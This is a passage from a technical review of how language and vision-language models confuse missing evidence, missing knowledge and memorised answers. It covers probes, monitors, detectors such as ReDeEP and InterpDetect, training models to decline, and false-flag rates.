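The next test is whether probes transfer between cells. Researchers would train a probe for missing evidence on facts the model knows, by comparing the memory-only and agreement conditions. They would then test it on facts the model doesn't know, by comparing the neither and context-only conditions, and repeat the test with the two sets swapped. They would test a probe for knowledge gaps the same way, training it at one level of evidence and testing it at the other. They should fix the layer before testing, use many different prompts and count each question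 once.

### Changing one signal at a time

The interventions need two separate questions to the model, because "I don't know" could mean that the passage lacks the figure or that the model can't recall it. One asks whether the passage gives the payment period, and the other asks whether the model knows the period from elsewhere. Let $r_E$ be how often the model reports missing evidence and $r_K$ how often it reports not knowing the fact. Changing the evidence signal $E$ and the knowledge signal $K$ in turn gives four effects:

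$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta r_E \text{ from } E & \Delta r_E \text{ from } K \\ \Delta r_K \text{ from } E & \Delta r_K \text{ from } K \end{pmatrix}$$

If the signals act independently, the effects on the diagonal should be large and the other two close to zero.

For example, researchers could copy the evidence signal from the memory-only condition into the agreement condition. The model should then report that the passage lacks the figure, but still answer 45 and report knowing it. Copying the knowledge signal from the neither condition into the memory-only condition should stop the model from answering 45, but the model should still correctly report that the passage lacks the figure. Both swaps should work in reverse too. Steering directions in TRAPSBench transferred only one way, so testing a swap in only one direction could give the wrong impression.

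Prior override needs its own intervention. Changing a conflict signal should affect how the model handles 60 in the input against a remembered 45, but not the conflict control. The model may represent the conflict but have no further signal for override, with memory contributing more to the final answer. In that case, a probe for override would be predicting the answer "45" and should fail on items where the remembered figure is different. The two proposed kinds of mirage, based on text cues and on imagined images, would need the same sort of selective test.

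### What the results would mean

The table shows the AUROC that a probe for missing evidence would have if the activations contained only one kind of signal and no noise. A "cannot answer" signal is high only when neither source has the answer.

| Comparison | Separate evidence signal | "Cannot answer" signal | Count of sources | Knowledge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only against agreement | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
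| Neither against context only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Memory only against context only | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| All four cells together | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The third row is the most useful, because only a separate evidence signal passes it. Neither of the overall scores of 0.75 and 0.875 comes from a signal specific to missing evidence, though both would look respectable in a paper. Real scores would be less tidy, but the columns should rank in the same order.

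Separate signals would also have to pass the intervention test. If changing either signal altered both reports and made the model decline in every condition, a general "cannot answer" signal would be the better explanation. The direction Lavi and colleagues found behaved somewhat like this, since adding it made models decline almost every question. They also report that combining two directions did not improve detection, although their data did not separate missing evidence from missing knowledge.

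Researchers can also test this by telling the model to use only the passage. This makes the memory-only questions unanswerable without changing the passage or the model's knowledge. A general "cannot answer" signal should then rise on those questions, while a signal for missing evidence should not change.

A third possibility is that the model has no stable signal for either state. Probes would then do well on the data they were trained on but fail with new wording or subjects, and interventions that worked with one prompt would fail with another. Given the conversation results of Kamiński and colleagues, this could happen even for missing information alone.

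A mixture of a common "cannot answer" signal and weaker signals for each cause is also plausible, given how much the directions in U-Space overlap. Researchers could check this by removing the common direction from the activations and repeating the comparisons. If the probes still passed the test in the third row of the table and the interventions remained selective, the weaker signals would be real.

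Negative results would need more care, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, and steering can fail because the probe's direction is not the one the model uses. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect hallucinations in models with more than a billion parameters, but steering along the probes' directions did not produce factual answers in any of the seven models it tested. If an intervention along one direction failed, the model might still have a separate signal elsewhere.

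## Using the distinction to check that answers rest on evidence

Researchers have not settled whether models represent missing evidence, missing knowledge and prior override separately. A monitor (a program that checks an answer before the user gets it) can still inspect the input and rerun the model to sort unsupported answers by cause.

In the contract example, ordinary code can confirm that the file loaded and isn't empty. The same check works for an image or the result of a tool call, such as a web search. A second model can then search the contract for a passage that gives the payment period. If there is none, the monitor has found that the evidence is missing without examining the answering model. If there is one and the answer contradicts it, the monitor can prompt the answering model for the figure in the clause, and then for its answer to the original question with no contract attached.

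| What the monitor finds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No passage gives the payment period | Evidence absent | Retrieve the missing page or ask the user for it |
| The contract adopts public standard terms, and the model can't recall them | Knowledge gap | Look the terms up, or decline |
| The clause says 45 and the model can report this, but it answers 30 with or without the contract | Prior override | Send the model back to the clause and have it answer from there |
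| The clause says 45, but the model can't report the figure when asked | Reading failure | Shorten the input or move the clause next to the question |

Operators can test such a monitor with planted cases. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from passages the system retrieves. Its "knowledge-gap canaries" are questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the documents. Despite the name, the model may well know these answers, so the canaries test for missing evidence. Any answer, even a true one, shows that the system went beyond its documents. The paper counts every such answer as a leak from memory, although a wrong answer could also be a confabulation.

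The paper also penalizes wrong answers more than refusals, so that guessing doesn't pay. For example, if a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

### When the remedy does not fit the cause

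Suppose the system retrieves the right clause, which sets a payment period of 45 days, but the model answers 30. A monitor that treats every unsupported answer as a failed search will search again. The question hasn't changed, so the search returns the same clause and the model repeats its answer. After three rounds, the operator has paid for three useless searches and four wrong answers. The monitor may also report that the contract doesn't state a payment period, which is false. Quoting the clause to the model and asking for the figure in it would have cost less and been more likely to work.

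A repeated search can fix an answer just by giving the model a second copy of a clause it already had. In that case, the original error may have been a reading failure like the one Karim and colleagues produced, so the monitor shouldn't record it as missing evidence.

The opposite mistake is to infer from a refusal that the model doesn't know the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it got 83.7% right. For example, when asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones. The retrieval had failed, and the instruction kept the model from using what it knew. A monitor that responded by looking up the fact elsewhere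 would be supplying something the model already knew.

### Scoring the use of context and memory

Running the model several times is slow, so some detectors try to measure its use of each source while it writes the answer. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, computed two scores from the activations of Llama models. The external context score compares each word the model writes with the parts of the passage that an attention head was reading. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, they take the 10% of passage tokens with the most attention and average their final-layer activations, giving $\bar x_n^{\ell,h}$. The score for token $n$ is the cosine similarity with that token's own final-layer activation:

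$$E_n^{\ell,h} = \cos\big(\bar x_n^{\ell,h},\, x_n^{L}\big).$$

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a layer's MLP changes the model's prediction. Early decoding turns the residual stream before and after the MLP into two probability distributions over the next token, and the score is the distance between them:

$$P_n^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_n^{\mathrm{mid},\ell})\,\|\,q(x_n^{\ell})\big).$$

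JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the distributions are identical. The detector averages a weighted difference over all the tokens of the response $r$:

$$H(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{n \in r}\Big(\alpha \sum_{\ell \in F} P_n^{\ell} \;-\; \beta \sum_{(\ell,h) \in A} E_n^{\ell,h}\Big).$$

Here $F$ is a set of MLPs in later layers, $A$ is a set of heads that copy information from the context, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive weights fitted to labeled examples. A high $H$ predicts a hallucination. A second version scores chunks of text instead of tokens.

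In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The table compares the AUROC of ReDeEP's better version with that of the best competing method on two datasets of document-based answers.

| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best other | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
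| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The gains on RAGTruth, the larger dataset, are small. A more basic problem with using the parametric knowledge score to sort errors by cause is that an MLP can change the prediction without recalling a fact. Sun and colleagues found that the MLPs changed the prediction less when the model knew the right answer than when it didn't know it and hallucinated. A high score could therefore mean that a learned answer of 30 overrode the clause or that the model had no answer and made one up, and these two errors need different remedies.

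*FACTUM* (2026) argues that both scores are imprecise because the context score mixes the documents with system instructions and the user's question, and early decoding is an unreliable guide to the residual stream. The formula in *ReDeEP* counts only passage tokens, so the first objection can apply only to code that departs from that formula. The second objection applies to the published method.

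In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the scores to questions about companies' financial reports. They used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so every sentence of an answer gets 448 context scores and 28 knowledge scores. They dropped redundant scores and trained a classifier on the remaining 341. It flags an answer if any sentence looks hallucinated.

| Detector | Qwen answers: precision | Qwen answers: recall | GPT-4.1 mini answers: precision | GPT-4.1 mini answers: recall |
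|---|---|---|---|---|
| *InterpDetect* | 63.9% | 89.8% | 62.9% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 77.3% | 93.0% | 91.7% | 66.3% |

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of hallucinations caught. The classifier and GPT-5 had similar F1 scores on the GPT-4.1 mini answers (75.4% and 76.9%) but made very different errors. The percentages fit a test set with 83 hallucinated answers, of which the classifier would have caught 78 and raised 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 would have caught 55 and raised 5 false alarms.

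The scores for the GPT-4.1 mini answers came from running those answers through Qwen. They can show that an answer fits the document poorly, but not how GPT-4.1 mini arrived at it. The internal pattern also differed between model families. In Llama 2, the heads whose scores best predicted hallucination tended to be copying heads, but Tan and colleagues found no such link in Qwen.

ReDeEP did less well in an outside test by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), reported in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They used TRIVIA+, a human-labeled dataset with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. ReDeEP's F1 fell from 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+ with Llama 2 7B, and from 0.612 to 0.531 with the 13B model. About 35% of the responses in TRIVIA+ are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.52. ReDeEP also couldn't process 14% to 22% of the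 responses because their contexts were too long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a plain prompt to judge the answers, scored 0.694.

Chen and colleagues also show that a detector's performance depends heavily on how the errors were produced. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models made naturally. Detectors may also fail when the prompt contains no context. *RAGognizer* (2026) compared detectors on prompts whose context agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it or was missing. All of them did much worse when it was missing, and the paper's own detector had the second-best AUROC in that condition, at 0.693.

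### Flagging conflicts before the answer

A monitor could also act before the model writes anything. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses GPT-4o to split the retrieved text into single statements and keeps those most similar to the question. The answering model then processes each statement, and a probe of its activations predicts whether the statement contradicts what the model learned in training. The system puts markers around the flagged statements. The team also fine-tuned the model to pay more attention to marked text by adding a term to its training loss:

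$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-a_{ij}),$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to marked token $j$, and $P$ contains all such pairs. Accuracy was best with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3. More weight increased attention to the conflicting text but made the answers worse.

Probes for three models were 97% to 98% accurate on the dataset of edited facts their training data came from, and 80% to 89% accurate on three question-answering sets. The full system raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 53.1% to 64.4% on FaithEval, a test with misleading contexts, and from 49.0% to 91.7% on single-step questions from ConFiQA. Most of the ConFiQA gain doesn't depend on the probe, since the system still scored 86.4% without it. The team had also trained the model on other ConFiQA questions. The probe mattered more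 on FaithEval, where F1 was 61.7% without a probe, 60.3% with random flags and 74.4% with the standard probe.

A flagged conflict doesn't always mean that the model overrode the passage. The remedy is also appropriate only when the model should follow the passage, which is right for the user's own contract but dangerous if someone has tampered with the retrieved text.

### Checking the image before releasing an answer

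For images, Miah and colleagues built a detector that decides whether an image is relevant to the question, unrelated or blank. It uses CLIP, a separate image encoder whose training placed matching pictures and texts close together. At each of the encoder's 32 layers, the detector finds the ten image patches most similar to the question and averages their similarity. It then combines four quantities:

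$$S = 0.50\,f + 0.25\,s + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,b.$$

Here $f$ is the final similarity between the whole image and the question, $s$ is the average patch similarity in the later half of the layers, $g$ is the gain over the earlier half, and $b$ is the slope across layers. A simple check of pixel values catches blank images. If the score is too low, the system returns a refusal instead of an answer from the model.

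Without the detector, models released mirages on between 57.3% and 75.0% of all inputs, depending on the model. The detector cut this to 7.5%. Exactly three quarters of the inputs had a blank or unrelated image, so a rate of 75% means that a model never declined, and 7.5% means that one in ten invalid images still got through. The detector also rejected some valid images. It classified 83.5% of inputs correctly, so it was wrong on 16.5%. Released mirages account for 7.5 points of that, and nearly all of the remaining 9 must be valid images that it rejected. Since valid images made up a quarter of the inputs, the detector rejected about a third of them.

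Because the detector never uses the answering model's activations, it works with closed models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, but it can only check whether the input is relevant. If a photograph clearly shows the payment clause and the model answers 30 from memory, the detector will correctly classify the image as relevant and let the wrong answer through. It can also miss a wrong image that looks plausible. On one set of chest X-rays, it could not tell the right patient's scan from another's (AUROC 0.497).

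A probe inside the answering model separated related from unrelated real images better than the CLIP score did. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.903, compared with 0.825 for the CLIP score. But the probe's AUROC fell to 0.813 at a layer the team hadn't tuned, and each new model would need its own probe.

Telling models to classify the image before answering helped the strongest ones a lot. Claude Opus 4.8's mirage rate fell from 57.3% to 11.5% and GPT-5.4's from 72.6% to 17.7%, while Gemma 3 4B's fell only from 73.9% to 60.7%. Combining the model's own classification with the CLIP features and pixel checks brought the mirage rates of all 14 models to between 5.9% and 7.2%.

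### Training models to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tries to remove the failure from the model itself. It starts from why ordinary training allows mirages. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a training loss only slightly above that of the best model overall if the questions give most answers away:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A;V \mid Q).$$

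The right-hand side is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Ordinary training also contains no missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't teach the model how to respond to them.

The method first trains the network that connects the image encoder to the language model, using a task that matches questions with their images. The second stage pairs each question with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. It trains the model to answer when given the right image and to refuse when given any of the other three. The table shows the results of retraining Qwen2.5-VL 7B on different examples, using only the second stage.

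| Training examples | Mirages on invalid images | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Valid and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% | 22.2% |

Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions did not teach it to detect a wrong image. This supports treating missing evidence as a separate training problem, but the result is about behavior and doesn't show that the model has a separate internal signal for missing evidence.

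Across 15 training runs on ten models, the full method cut the mirage rate on invalid images from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The language model that judged the replies counted more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower. In four runs on the same model that differed only in random seed, the model declined to answer for 3.5% to 25.0% of valid images. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most, so part of the improvement comes from a greater readiness to decline.

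Training kept more correct answers than filtering, which can discard answers but can't improve them as training can. At a mirage rate of about 6%, the trained Qwen model correctly answered 45.4% of questions about valid images. Filtering the original model's answers with another image encoder gave a similar mirage rate but left 38.4% correct, and filtering them with a hidden-state probe left 40.2%.

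### Models that notice the problem and answer anyway

Models can detect that a problem is missing information and still answer it. Lavi and colleagues showed this with probes, and Gu and colleagues found it in models' written reasoning. The table compares two attempted fixes, and its first two percentage columns cover incomplete problems.

| Model and method | Mentions the problem | Declines | Complete problems solved |
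|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| With an instruction to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, original | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| With an instruction to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The original models declined in only about 40% of the cases in which they had identified the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems narrowed this gap between identifying and declining. It is unclear how much of the gap remained for Qwen, because the paper reports its detection rate after this training as 69.4% in the main table but 77.8% in the text.

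Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to write a verdict, answerable or unanswerable, before it tries to solve the problem. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model has to stop and decline. The reward depends partly on whether the final reply matches the verdict, so the training directly selects for near-perfect agreement between detection and refusal. The training achieved this, but it didn't make Qwen much better at detection than the instruction did, and Qwen still missed 27% of the incomplete problems. Both models also solved about 4 to 5 percentage points fewer complete problems than before.

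A monitor could get part of this benefit without training. If it held back every answer whose reasoning mentioned missing information, the original Qwen model would in effect decline 52.9% of the incomplete problems instead of 21.1%. The monitor would also hold back any correct answers whose reasoning raised the same doubt and then resolved it.

### Whether probes add anything to the visible text

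A September 2026 audit challenges the value of internal probes more directly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions from logical premises. The researchers then predicted whether each conclusion was correct, using either the model's activations or ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness.

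With labels from crude keyword matching, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probes 0.856. When two language models judged correctness instead, the text features scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818 on a four-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a program can detect without access to activations. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty also beat every probe. Kazei's comparison with text classifiers gave a similar result for obscure facts.

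Probes did win when the answer had to be "yes" or "no", which leaves no room for clues in the wording. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although half of the conclusions were false. A probe could still separate true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But most of this information was also available in the model's output scores. Villuri and colleagues took the margin

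$$m(x) = \text{score}(\text{yes}) - \text{score}(\text{no}),$$

which separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.887. The margin was always positive, so the model always said "yes". Requiring it to exceed a fitted threshold instead of zero raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the margin had shrunk to 0.989 against 0.980.

This objection is strong against probes that only predict whether an answer is wrong, but weaker against probes for the cause, because "30 days" looks the same whether the model recalled it or guessed it. The audit used logic problems and did not test probes that distinguish context from memory. In Brink and colleagues' study, source probes clearly outperformed classifiers that used only the text. Still, anyone proposing a probe as a monitor should compare it with the visible text, the output scores and a plain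 model judge, since each of these takes fewer resources or is easier to obtain.

### How many flags are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when the failure is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers with the failure, $t$ the share of failures the detector catches and $f$ the share of sound answers it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

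Suppose a detector for prior override catches 90% of overrides and wrongly flags 10% of other answers. The table shows what happens with 10,000 answers.

| Overrides among 10,000 answers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 31% |
| 500 | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 99% |

Benchmarks resemble the top row more than the bottom one. For example, about 43% of the sentences used to train *InterpDetect* were hallucinated. Conflicts are probably much rarer in practice. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that real retrieved text rarely conflicts with a model's memory, and that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models resist their context. If 1% of retrieved statements conflicted with memory, and a conflict probe was right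 87.5% of the time on both conflicting and non-conflicting statements, about 93% of its flags would be false.

If 1% of answers are unsound, the detector in the table would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 100 sound answers for most of its flags to be right. A more realistic plan is to use this faster detector to choose which answers get a slower test, such as rerunning the model with the figure in the clause changed. The slower test would then run on 1,080 answers instead of 10,000. If it had the same error rates as the detector and its errors were independent, it would leave 81 correct flags and 99 false ones. In practice, the errors are likely to overlap, because both tests may fail on the same confusing contracts.

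The harm from a false flag also depends on the remedy it triggers. An unnecessary search wastes a little time, but pushing the model to rely on a passage can replace a correct answer with a wrong one if the passage is irrelevant or false. That second remedy therefore needs a stricter threshold.

### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of the internal detectors come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Their details may not carry over to larger models, since the link between hallucination and copying heads didn't carry over from Llama 2 to a small Qwen model. The probe's advantage in the yes-or-no test also shrank as the models grew, which suggests that output scores may capture more of the useful information in larger models. That trend comes from one task and one model family, so we can't use it to predict how a frontier model behaves when a contract conflicts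 with its memory.

Some problems become less severe in larger models but don't disappear. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate of mirages on invalid images fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. Training to decline to answer still lowered the rate in the two larger models, to 10.5% and 10.1% respectively.

The other limit is that outsiders can't probe the activations of a closed model, and scores from a small stand-in only show how the stand-in processes the text. The developer can run such probes, but would have to refit them and check them with a crossed design for each new model, since a change in the model could change what a probe detects.

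Input-swapping tests don't have this limitation, and they work for files and tool results as well as images. They should include plausible substitutes as well as blanks. For example, a search tool might return another supplier's contract with a 30-day payment clause. The file would load, the passage would look relevant and the answer would match it, so the monitor would have to check that the contract names the right supplier.
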